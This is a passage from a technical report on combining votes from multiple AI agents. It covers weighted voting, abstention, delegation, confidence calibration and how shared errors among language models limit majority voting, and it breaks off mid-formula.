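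In some groups, it is optimal for the less competent members to abstain. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* shows that in groups of fewer than six, every potentially optimal rule belongs to one of four classes. Two of these classes leave some members without a vote. In one, a single expert decides, and in the other, the most competent members decide by simple majority.

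### What errors in the weights cost

A designer has to estimate accuracies, and the estimates will be wrong. Small errors often do no harm, because decisions depend only on which combinations of members can outvote the rest, and different weights can produce the same combinations. In Shapley and Grofman's group, the best weights, scaled to add up to one, are 0.39 for each strong member and 0.07 for each of the others. Weights of 0.26 and 0.16 give the same result on every question, and so do 0.47 and 0.02.

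Larger errors matter, and so does their direction. The following figures are for one agent with an accuracy of 0.9 and six with an accuracy of 0.6, when the designer estimates the strong agent's accuracy correctly but misjudges the others'.

| Designer's estimate for the weak agents | Weak votes needed to overrule the strong agent | Group right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | Cannot overrule it | 90.0% |
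| 0.59 to 0.63 | 6 | 90.1% |
| 0.63 to 0.75 | 5 | 88.6% |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 4 | 79.3% |

Underestimating the weak agents lowers the group's result by at most 0.1 points, while overestimating them can lower it by nearly 11. When a designer is unsure how good the weaker agents are in a group like this, a low estimate is safer.

Silencing the weaker agents is risky because the group is then only as accurate as the strong agent. Suppose a designer silences four agents that are each right 60% of the time because a fifth seems to be right 90% of the time. If the fifth agent's true accuracy is 70%, the group is right 70% of the time, compared with 71.7% under an equal vote. If its true accuracy is only 60%, the group does 8.3 points worse than an equal vote. The break-even accuracy is about 73%, so silence is still better here if the designer has overestimated the strong agent by as much as 17 points.

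### Delegation and the concentration of votes

An agent delegates when it gives its vote to another agent, which then casts both votes. In liquid democracy, a voting system built on this idea, people can vote on each question themselves or give their vote to someone they trust, who may be able to pass it on again.

Unlike abstention, delegation doesn't require the weaker agents to coordinate. In the opening case, the group does worst when only one of the two weaker agents abstains. If that agent instead delegates to the strong agent, the strong agent holds two of the three votes, and the group is right 90% of the time whatever the other weaker agent does.

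The main danger of delegation is that too many votes end up with too few agents. If 20 agents are each right 60% of the time and one is right 65% of the time, a majority vote among all 21 is right 83.1% of the time. Each weaker agent might reasonably delegate to the slightly better one, but if all 20 do so, the group's accuracy falls to 65% because it loses 20 independent opinions.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether a delegation rule can avoid this. They considered local rules, in which each voter's decision depends only on the voters she is connected to, and assumed that people delegate only to someone better informed. A good rule should "do no harm", meaning that delegation never makes a large group more than negligibly worse than direct voting would. It should also have "positive gain", meaning that delegation makes some groups better by at least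 a fixed amount, however large they are (both terms are from *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, 2026). Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule can guarantee both. As *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains, a local rule cannot detect that a few voters have collected many votes.

The solution is to cap how many votes one delegate can hold, which requires someone who can see the whole network. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) describes such a central cap as enough to make delegation at least as accurate as direct voting. In *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021), delegation is safe in large groups if the largest number of votes anyone holds grows more slowly than the group and delegation raises the average accuracy behind each vote by at least a fixed amount. In the group of 21, a cap of three votes would limit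 the loss to about two points, and the group would be right 81.0% of the time.

The designer of an AI system can usually see the whole network, so a cap is easy to add. But if the designer also decides where every vote goes, delegation is just a weighted vote with whole-number weights, and log-odds weights will do at least as well when the agents' errors are independent and their accuracies are known. Delegation offers more than a weighted vote when the agents choose their own delegates, for example because one agent recognizes that another has the document needed to answer a question.

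### Delegation and abstention in experiments

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, compared delegation with abstention. In their model, some members are known experts who are all equally accurate. The others each know their own accuracy, which lies between 0.5 and the experts' level. Each non-expert can either vote or opt out, which means delegating to a randomly chosen expert under one rule and abstaining under the other.

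They prove that with at least two non-experts, delegation always has an equilibrium in which the group does better than if everyone votes, while abstention does not guarantee one. The result depends on some non-experts having accuracy close to chance. With a single expert and an odd number of voters, delegation has no advantage if even the least accurate non-expert passes the squared-odds test.

The possible improvements are predicted to be small for the groups in the first experiment, where the experts had an accuracy of 0.7 and the others' accuracies were spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7.

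| Group | All vote | Best delegation | Best abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, 1 expert | 71.7% right | 73.1% right, 22% of non-experts delegate | 72.4% right, 40% of non-experts abstain |
| 15 members, 3 experts | 83.2% right | 84.3% right, 16% of non-experts delegate | 84.9% right, 40% of non-experts abstain |

Fewer members should delegate than abstain. In the group of five, a non-expert should delegate only if her accuracy is below 0.54, but should abstain if it is below 0.58. Delegation changes the balance of the vote more because it gives the expert another vote as well as removing the weaker one. If the expert is much better than everyone else, the two rules perform almost equally well. With an expert at 0.9 and four others between 0.5 and 0.7, either rule raises the group's accuracy by about 14% of its original level, and the difference between them is less than 0.01%.

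In the experiment, 300 participants played a guessing game like Morton and Tyran's. They abstained about as often as they should have, but delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the rules, because the rules usually led to the same decision. Mooers and colleagues therefore resampled their data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times, and compared the rules only on decisions where they disagreed. In groups of five, having everyone vote was right more often than delegation in 70% of the simulations, and more often than abstention in 44%. In groups of 15, the figures were 67% and 31%.

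A second experiment, run online with 550 participants, removed the exact probabilities. Participants watched moving dots for one second and judged whether some were drifting left or right. The experts were the participants with the best recent results. Again people delegated much more than they abstained, and delegation did worse than having everyone vote in 87% to 97% of simulations, depending on group size. Abstention came closer to the results of having everyone vote, but did no better overall. The experts were only slightly better than the rest, which is one reason to be cautious about opting out here. In the easier version of the task, the experts were right 63% of the time and the others 58%, but participants believed the experts were right 71% of the time.

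Mooers and colleagues suggest that people compare themselves with the expert and forget what everyone else is doing. With only two agents, delegating to the better one would always be right. Participants whose hints were at least 65% reliable still delegated 37% of the time in groups of five, but abstained only 9% of the time. Telling an agent to compare itself with only one other carries the same risk for delegation as for abstention, and too much delegation usually does more harm because it concentrates votes.

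### Delegation among samples from one model

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, applied delegation to repeated answers from a single language model, using a method that needs no answer key. They asked the very small model Qwen3-1.7B each question 128 times and divided the answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group acts as one voter and backs its most common answer. It keeps a larger share of its vote if its eight answers agree, and passes the rest to groups whose written reasoning is similar. Those groups keep part of what they receive and pass on the rest, until no weight is left to pass on.

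On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Most of the effect came from 8,099 questions on which fewer than 12 of the 16 groups agreed. Accuracy on those questions rose from 28.0% to 30.2%, because delegation corrected 366 wrong majority answers and replaced 185 right ones with wrong ones. A perfect method for choosing among the 16 answers would have reached 33.9% on the same questions.

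Sakai and colleagues also derived a condition for when delegation overturns a majority. Suppose k of n voters back answer A and m back answer B, with k at least as large as m. Let r be the weight a side gives away divided by the weight it keeps, and let λ be the share of the given-away weight that goes to the other side. Then B wins if

n × (r_A × λ_A − r_B × λ_B) > k − m.

On one philosophy question, ten groups reached the wrong answer by unrelated arguments, and six reached the right one by similar reasoning. The majority kept 29% of its weight and sent 53% of the rest to the minority. The minority kept 33% and sent 48% of the rest to the majority. The left side of the condition comes to 5.4, more than the margin of 4, so the minority won. This simplified condition correctly predicted the outcome of 96.5% of the contested questions it covered. It also implies that a 12 to 4 majority can't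 lose if it keeps at least two thirds of its weight.

The condition does not depend on which answer is correct, so delegation also strengthens confident mistakes. On an engineering question, the groups that chose the wrong answer were more consistent than those that chose the right one, and the wrong answer won.

Several attempts to improve the method failed. When the model was asked whether its own answers were true, its ratings predicted correctness slightly worse than chance. The quarter of voters with the highest self-ratings were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all voters. Giving more weight to delegates that seemed better never helped and significantly reduced accuracy in 11 of 25 configurations.

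The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from delegation, because the baselines don't include a plain vote weighted by the same consistency scores. Those scores accounted for most of the difference between versions of the method. But the gain disappeared when the voters' reasoning looked almost equally similar, which suggests it matters who receives the votes. The test also covers only one small model, sampled with settings that make its answers unusually varied.

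### Learning weights without an answer key

Weighting votes by log-odds requires knowing each model's accuracy, which is normally measured on questions with known answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the weights from how well one model's answers predict another's.

With two options, the idea takes only a little algebra. Independent agents with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

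(2a − 1) × (2b − 1) = 2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1.

In the opening case, the strong agent agrees with each weaker one on 58% of questions, and the two weaker agents agree with each other on 52%. The right-hand side is therefore 0.16 for the first two pairs and 0.04 for the third. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64 for the strong agent. If it is better than chance, its accuracy must be 0.9. The method needs many questions, because 52% agreement is hard to distinguish from 50%. It also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that share mistakes agree more often, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

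Ai and colleagues also extend the best weights to questions with K options:

w = log((K − 1) × p / (1 − p)).

When there are two options, six agents with accuracy 0.6 must agree to outweigh one agent with accuracy 0.9, but three are enough when there are four options. Independent agents seldom choose the same wrong answer when there are three wrong answers, so their agreement is stronger evidence. In a simulation with agents of accuracy 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, voting with the best weights was more accurate than the best single agent by one percentage point with two options and by five with four.

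The gains on real questions were smaller. Four models from different developers, including GPT-4o, answered questions from three datasets.

| Dataset | Equal vote | Learned weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (which of two responses is better) | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, four options) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN (who will drop out of a health program) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

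Learned weights beat an equal vote every time, but on MMLU the best model alone did even better. Ai and colleagues object that finding the best model requires an answer key. The objection is fair for unlabeled data, but many designers could label a few hundred questions.

On both MMLU and ARMMAN, keeping the weaker models silent worked better than weighting their votes. The four stronger models scored 89.3% on MMLU with a plain equal vote. When four weaker models from the same developers joined, the group scored between 88.5% and 88.6% with learned weights. The drop on ARMMAN was smaller. If voters were independent and their weights perfect, adding members would never lower accuracy, so the loss must come from estimation errors, shared mistakes or both.

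### What a vote leaves out

Even perfectly weighted voting uses only the agents' votes, so it can lose some of the evidence behind them. In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analyze this loss with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Under the theorem, one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Votes are computed from the evidence the agents hold, so no vote can be more informative than the pooled evidence. They show that the same is true of debate. The theorem does not give the size of the loss.

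The loss can be considerable. Suppose each weaker agent in the opening case knows the answer to 20% of questions and guesses on the rest. It is still right 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), and an equal vote is still right 79.2% of the time. If the agents can report when they know the answer, the group can follow them on those questions and the strong agent on the others. At least one weaker agent knows the answer to 36% of questions, so the group is right 93.6% of the time. Silence alone provides most of that benefit. If the weaker agents vote only when they know the answer, and a coin breaks ties, the group is right 92.0% of the time. Abstaining question by question shows the group when a weaker agent knows the answer, which a permanent weight can't do.

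To use more of the agents' evidence, Zhang and colleagues estimate how probable each agent considers each option, then multiply the agents' probabilities for each option. This amounts to log-odds weighting with a new weight for every question. They tested the method on six sets of multiple-choice questions, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampling each model five times per question. It beat a majority vote over all 25 answers on every set, by 1.7 to 3.0 points.

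Multiplying the agents' probabilities brought only marginal gains unless they were calibrated first. Giving each agent its own additional weight, learned from about 300 examples, did worse on all six sets than treating the agents equally. With so little data, the weights contained enough error to do more harm than good. The product is exact only if the agents' evidence is independent. When the evidence overlaps, the method counts some of it more than once and produces overconfident probabilities.

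### Choosing for a particular group

The right choice depends mostly on what the designer knows. If the designer cannot tell the agents apart, an equal vote is the natural starting point. If one agent is clearly better and there are only a few others, the designer should let that agent decide alone. Weighted votes would lead to the same decisions, but the designer would also have to pay to run the other agents.

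Weights are useful when a group has several strong agents or many weak ones, and the designer has enough test questions to estimate accuracy well. The designer can often get the same result with fewer queries by asking the weaker agents only when their votes could matter. In Shapley and Grofman's group, the three weaker members are needed only when the strong pair disagrees, which happens on 18% of questions.

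If agents can tell which questions they know the answer to, the designer should use that information before adjusting permanent voting weights. Asking agents for calibrated probabilities preserves the most information, but letting them abstain also works if they do so on the questions they don't know the answer to. Delegation is suitable when an agent knows who is better informed on a particular question. The designer should cap the number of votes any one agent can hold.

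## Finding out which agents are less informed

The rules for abstaining, weighting and delegating all depend on the agents' accuracy, which a designer has to estimate. An agent's record on questions with known answers shows how well it does in general. To judge whether the agent is likely to answer the current question correctly, the designer also needs some sign of its confidence, such as whether it gives the same answer when asked again.

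### How many test questions are enough

Suppose an agent with accuracy p answers n test questions, and getting one right doesn't change its chance of getting the next one right. Luck will push its score above or below p. The typical size of that difference is the standard error:

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

If an agent with accuracy 0.6 answers 100 questions, its score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so it scores between 50% and 70% in about 95% of such tests. An agent with accuracy 0.7 scores between 61% and 79% equally often. The weaker agent ties or beats the stronger one in about 8% of tests. A ten-point gap on a single test of this size could easily be due to luck.

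The next table shows how many questions each agent must answer for the designer to have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Accuracies compared | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.90 | About 30 |
| 0.60 and 0.80 | About 80 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | About 350 |
| 0.60 and 0.65 | About 1,500 |

These figures assume that the agents' errors are unrelated. Language models often miss the same questions, so they are easier to compare if they all take the same test. Suppose the two agents have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7, and one is right and the other wrong on only 20% of questions. The standard error of the gap between their scores on 100 questions is then 4.4 points instead of 6.7, and about 150 questions are enough instead of 350.

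A 100-question test can be enough to decide who votes, because mistakes about agents close to the cut-off do little harm and larger mistakes are unlikely. If two agents join one with accuracy 0.8, the squared-odds rule gives a cut-off of 0.67. Wrongly admitting two agents at 0.65 lowers the group's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while admitting two at 0.60 lowers it by 5.6. An agent at 0.60 scores 67 or more out of 100 only about 9% of the time.

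A designer who tests many agents and picks the top scorer will overestimate its accuracy. If ten agents are all 70% accurate and make independent errors, the top score on 100 questions will average about 77%. The designer should test the winner again on new questions before giving it the sole vote.

### Accuracy by kind of question

An overall test score can rank agents wrongly if the test has a different mix of questions from the work they will do. Suppose one agent is right on 90% of legal questions and 60% of medical ones, while another is right on 70% of both. On a test with equal numbers of each, the first agent scores 75% and the second 70%. If the questions in actual use are 80% medical and 20% legal, the first agent is right 66% of the time and the second 70%.

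Public test results can help with a first guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, scores models separately in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Because performance varies by field, Artificial Analysis recommends that when knowledge matters, models be chosen for the particular use rather than by general performance.

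Measuring each kind of question separately takes more data. If a designer divides 1,000 test questions evenly among ten kinds, each estimate has a standard error of up to five points. The designer can make the estimates more stable by treating the agent's overall accuracy as a small number of earlier results. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time overall but gets only 12 of 20 tax questions right. If the designer counts the overall record as 20 earlier tax questions, 16 of them right, the estimate for tax becomes 28 out of 40, or 70%, instead of 60%. The overall record should count for less if the agent's accuracy varies a lot between kinds.

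### Karge's confidence gate

The agents in Karge's model use the same kind of counting to learn whether they are reliable enough to vote. Each agent has a fixed accuracy that it doesn't know, and gets feedback on a series of practice questions before it votes or abstains on a final one.

The agent's belief about its accuracy is a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), which assigns a probability to every range of accuracies between 0 and 1. An agent with no prior opinion starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all accuracies as equally likely. It adds one to α after each right answer and one to β after each wrong answer. Its estimated accuracy is α / (α + β), and the distribution narrows around this estimate as the counts grow. Beta(2, 3) and Beta(20, 30) both give an estimate of 0.4, but the probability that the agent is better than a coin toss is 31% under the first and about 8% under the second.

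The decision to vote uses two thresholds. One is a critical accuracy that the agent should exceed, such as 0.5. The other is how sure the agent must be that it exceeds it. Karge defines the agent's confidence as

C = Pr(accuracy > critical accuracy),

and the agent votes only if C is above the second threshold, the abstention threshold. This is confidence in the agent's general ability, so it is the same for every question the agent might face next.

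An agent that starts at Beta(1, 1) and gets three practice questions right and two wrong ends up with the belief Beta(4, 3). If the critical accuracy is 0.5, then C, the probability that the agent's accuracy exceeds it, equals the chance of at most three heads in six tosses of a fair coin, which is 42/64, or about 0.66. The agent votes if the abstention threshold is 0.5 and abstains if it is 0.75. Its estimated accuracy is 0.57 in both cases, which is above the critical accuracy, so it abstains under the stricter threshold for lack of evidence.

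Karge also proves a lower bound on how often the group is right. Suppose agent i has accuracy pᵢ and passes its gate with probability vᵢ. If right votes count as +1 and wrong ones as −1, the expected margin for the right answer is

M = sum of (2pᵢ − 1) × vᵢ over all agents.

With T rounds, of which the first T − 1 are practice, and a positive expected margin, the group is right with probability at least

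1 − exp(−M² / (2S)), where S = sum of [(T − 1) × (2pᵢ − 1)² + 4] over all agents.

In the proof, an observer learns the agents' results one at a time and updates a forecast of the final margin. A practice result can move the forecast by at most |2pᵢ − 1|, because it affects only whether the agent will vote. The agent's final answer can move it by at most 2. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then bounds the probability that the margin falls a given amount below its expected value.

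The bound requires each agent's answers to be independent of the other agents' answers and of its own answers in other rounds. The practice questions must come from the same mix as the final one, and agents must get feedback on every practice answer, including those they would not have published. To show that the group's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows, Karge also assumes that the average accuracy of all agents exceeds 0.5 by a fixed margin and that every agent with an accuracy of at least 0.5 has some minimum chance of passing its gate.

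### What the simulation shows about strict gates

Karge tested the gate in simulations in which half the agents had accuracy 0.35 and half had 0.75. Each simulation had 20 rounds, 19 of them for practice, and the critical accuracy was 0.5. Groups with the gate were right more often than groups in which everyone voted. They did better even when the more accurate agents started out pessimistic about themselves and the less accurate ones optimistic, because practice corrected their beliefs.

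The advantage disappeared when the gate was very strict. The following figures, calculated for 50 agents in the same setup, show why. A tie counts as a failure, as in Karge's model.

| Abstention threshold | Agents at 0.75 who vote | Agents at 0.35 who vote | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, everyone votes | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 47% | Almost none | 95% |
| 0.999 | 11% | Almost none | 70% |

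At the strictest setting, an agent must get at least 17 of its 19 practice questions right. Few agents at 0.75 manage this, so the group usually has only a handful of votes, and about 5% of the time it has none.

The lower bound is too loose to help a designer choose a group. For the 50 agents with a threshold of 0.5, it guarantees a success rate of only 17%, while the actual rate is 99%. The group would need about 600 such agents for the bound to reach 90%. Extra practice can weaken the guarantee, because each practice round makes S larger. With 99 practice rounds instead of 19, the guaranteed success rate falls to 7%, although the agents can judge their own accuracy better.

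Half of the simulated agents are worse than chance, and removing such agents helps almost any majority vote, so abstention looks especially good in the simulation. In a typical group of AI agents, it is harder to decide whether agents that are better than chance but much weaker than the others should vote. A critical accuracy of 0.5 lets most of them vote. For example, each agent with an accuracy of 0.6 in the opening case would pass the gate 81% of the time after 19 practice questions.

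A designer can keep Karge's method and change the critical accuracy. If two voters join one whose accuracy is 0.9, each needs an accuracy above 0.75 for the majority vote to be more accurate than the first voter alone. With a critical accuracy of 0.75 and an abstention threshold of 0.5, an agent whose accuracy is 0.6 would meet the threshold for voting only 7% of the time. The designer has to recalculate the critical accuracy whenever the group changes, but the agents can still update their beliefs as before.

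### Confidence in a single answer

Karge's agents cannot tell an easy question from a hard one. To abstain on particular questions, an agent needs a confidence score for each answer. Language models offer several:

- Token probabilities show how likely the model considered each piece of text it wrote. A developer can average them over the whole response or only over the final answer.
- Stated confidence is a number the model gives when asked how sure it is.
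- Agreement is the share of repeated samples that reach the same answer.
- A self-rating comes from showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true.

A useful score must separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Calibration is a separate property. A model with 99% confidence in every right answer and 98% in every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated if half its answers are wrong.

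Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured both properties in nine small open models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. The first two columns of figures below are the paper's averages over 36 combinations of model and question set. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual share of right answers. The last two columns are calculated for an agent with accuracy 0.6 that votes only when its recalibrated confidence is above 0.75, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

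| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error | Questions on which the agent votes | Votes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, final answer | 0.622 | 0.296 | 7% | 78% |
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 0.268 | 9% | 79% |
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.655 | 0.197 | 13% | 80% |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.836 | 0.090 | 39% | 88% |

With the three weaker signals, the agent can rarely be sure enough to vote, so the group would lose little by leaving it out altogether. Agreement lets it vote on nearly 40% of questions. The designer should apply the 0.75 threshold to each answer rather than to the average. If the same agent used agreement to answer the half of the questions it was surest about, it would be right on 84% of them overall, but the least certain of those answers would be right only about 65% of the time.

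Asking a model the same question 100 times takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate from a single response how often the model would repeat its answer. For each training question, they sampled a main answer and a few more, and recorded which of the others matched it. One match or mismatch is weak evidence about a single question, but averaging over many questions with similar responses shows how often such answers repeat. With five samples per training question and no answer key, the predictor reached an AUROC of 0.708 and a calibration error of 0.084. The same method trained on known answers reached 0.732 and 0.051.

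Agreement between a model's answers can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. All nine models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may give different results. Stated confidence did poorly even though Zollo and colleagues chose the best of ten prompts for it. Self-ratings may be no better in small models, since they predicted correctness slightly worse than chance in Sakai and colleagues' delegation study.

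Confidence is also hard to interpret when an agent takes many steps to reach an answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. A designer should therefore check calibration at the step where the agents vote.

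When an answer depends on documents, a separate checker can look for missing evidence. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, broke scientific claims into smaller conditions and used another model to judge whether the available text supported or contradicted each one. The system abstained when that model found neither strong support nor strong contradiction. Across six language models, abstaining substantially reduced errors among the claims the system still answered. The method suits an agent that reasons well but may not have retrieved the right document, because it doesn't rely on the agent to notice that evidence is missing.

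### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, cited by Karge, explain that models often answer when they should abstain because tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only raise the score. A model that developers train and select on such tests will learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues recommend giving credit for admitting uncertainty and telling the model how confident it must be before answering.

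A penalty for wrong answers has a similar effect. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining scores zero. A model with confidence c expects to gain

c − k × (1 − c)

by answering, which is positive only if c is above k / (1 + k). A penalty of one point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of two above 67%, and a penalty of three above 75%. The last two match the cut-offs for two voters joining a single agent at 0.8 or 0.9. A model can therefore follow the incentives of a one-point penalty perfectly and still vote too often in a strong group.

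AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, so its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped the questions that had become too easy. On that version, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

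The test also has a "hallucination rate". This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The lowest rates on version 1.1 were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The published scores imply a rate of about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, although it knew more of the answers than Gemini 4 Carbon.

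| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or no answer | 37% | 10% |
| Right, among all right or wrong answers | 93% | 76% |

These figures are calculated from the published scores and rounded. Claude Fable 5.1 would probably be the better voter if both models had to answer every question, but if they can abstain, a vote from Gemini 4 Carbon is more reliable, with odds of about 13 against 3. Part of that advantage may come from answering easier questions, so the designer should compare the two models on questions that both chose to answer.

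A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in an earlier ranking, at 1%. A model could reach 0% by never answering. The designer needs to know both how often an agent votes and how often those votes are right.

Developers can reduce guessing without adding much knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51% on the original version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. Models also change quickly. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A designer who replaces a model should test the new version, because it may abstain on different questions.

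Several earlier studies cited by Zollo and colleagues suggest that the extra training behind reasoning models tends to make them overconfident and poor at abstaining. One is AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues of how well models decline questions they cannot answer. The newer results show that some leading models now often decline when they don't know a fact. But AA-Omniscience tests only factual recall, so these results don't show whether the same models notice when a question is missing information or rests on a false assumption.

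### Crowds that choose their own questions

People can often tell which facts they know. Bennett and colleagues (2018) found that crowds whose members chose which questions to answer were more accurate than crowds whose members were assigned questions.

A large group can be much more accurate if people abstain when they don't know the answer. If 21 people each know the answer to 20% of yes-or-no questions and guess independently on the rest, a majority vote of all 21 is right 82.6% of the time. If people vote only when they know the answer, and a coin flip decides when nobody knows, the group is right 99.5% of the time. Even if a quarter of the people who don't know an answer wrongly think they do, and vote, the group is still right about 94% of the time.

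Some people deciding whether to abstain need to judge only whether they know something. Participants in Morton and Tyran's experiments had to judge whether their votes would help, given what the others knew, and many got it wrong. AI agents are likely to have the same trouble with this second judgment. An agent may notice that it has no source for an answer, but this doesn't tell it whether an answer it holds with 70% confidence would help the group.

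### Whether the agent or the designer should decide

The designer should usually set the participation threshold, because it depends on how accurate the other agents are and how many of them vote, and an agent normally sees neither. Each agent can still provide the information the decision depends on: its answer, a confidence score and a note of any document it lacked.

The designer should not compare raw confidence scores from different models. If one model is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence and another is right 88% of the time, a single cut-off of 85% would admit both. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, dealt with this by converting each model's scores into probabilities before combining them. They fitted the conversion on labeled questions, using the formula

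recalibrated confidence = σ(a × ln c − b × ln(1 − c) + d),

where c is the raw score, σ turns log odds back into a probability, and a, b and d are numbers fitted separately for each model. If a and b are both 1 and d is 0, the score stays the same. The fitted numbers lower the scores of an overconfident model and raise those of an underconfident one.

The designer can then apply one cut-off to the recalibrated scores and check the result on new questions. This check takes more data than measuring overall accuracy because it uses only the answers that pass the cut-off. If an agent votes on 39% of 300 questions and is right on 88% of those votes, the standard error of its 88% accuracy is three percentage points. On test questions, the designer should record an agent's answer even when the agent would abstain. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether the cut-off is excluding correct answers.

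The decision to abstain is sometimes better left to the agent. If an agent needed a particular contract to answer and couldn't open it, it should abstain without waiting for a confidence calculation. The designer can check the reason in the agent's log.

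## What shared errors change

The thresholds and weights in the earlier sections assume that agents make mistakes independently. Language models often make the same mistakes, and this changes which agents should abstain. A strong agent that duplicates another may be able to abstain without making the group's decision worse, while a weaker agent that makes different mistakes should still vote.

### Error correlation and the effective number of voters

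Error correlation measures how much more often two agents are wrong together than they would be by chance. If the agents have accuracies p and q and are both wrong with probability b, their error correlation is

ρ = (b − (1 − p)(1 − q)) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

If two agents with accuracy 0.8 make errors independently, they are both wrong on 4% of questions and ρ is 0. If they are both wrong on 8%, ρ is 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25. If they miss exactly the same 20%, ρ is 1. When the agents have different accuracies, ρ can't reach 1. For accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, the maximum is 0.41, which occurs when the weaker agent misses every question the stronger one misses.

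The effective number of voters translates this correlation into votes. Suppose n agents all have accuracy p, and every pair has error correlation ρ. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each answer has variance p(1 − p) and each pair of answers has covariance ρ × p(1 − p). The share of right votes then has variance

p(1 − p) / n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With m independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

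effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Eight votes at ρ = 0.3 are therefore worth about 2.6 independent votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so no number of agents with that correlation is worth more than about 3.3 independent votes. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the same derivation and notes that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth about ten independent ones. The formula describes how much the vote share varies from question to question, but it doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

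### The error floor

Agents can share a cause of error, such as a misleading phrase in the question or a false claim common in their training data. Aksu proves that as a group of interchangeable agents grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which shared causes push the agents' accuracy below one half. Adding agents can't bring a large group's error rate below that share, because the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong on those questions.

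Two groups can have the same error correlation and very different floors. Suppose the agents in both groups are right 80% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.25. In one group, they are always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half. In the other, they are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but the remaining fifth are misleading, and they are right on those only 40% of the time.

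| Agents voting | Group right, half the questions harder | Group right, a fifth of the questions misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 82.4% | 84.8% |
| 21 | 91.3% | 83.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 80.0% |

Neither group is ever equivalent to more than four independent voters. With very many agents, though, the majority vote is always right in the first case and no more accurate than a single agent in the second. When some questions are misleading, three agents also do better than 21.

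Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the floor for a standard statistical model called a Gaussian copula. Each agent has a hidden score on each question, made up of a part that all agents share and a part of its own. It answers wrongly if the score is too low. If every agent has accuracy p and the hidden scores have correlation r, the error floor is

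Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √r),

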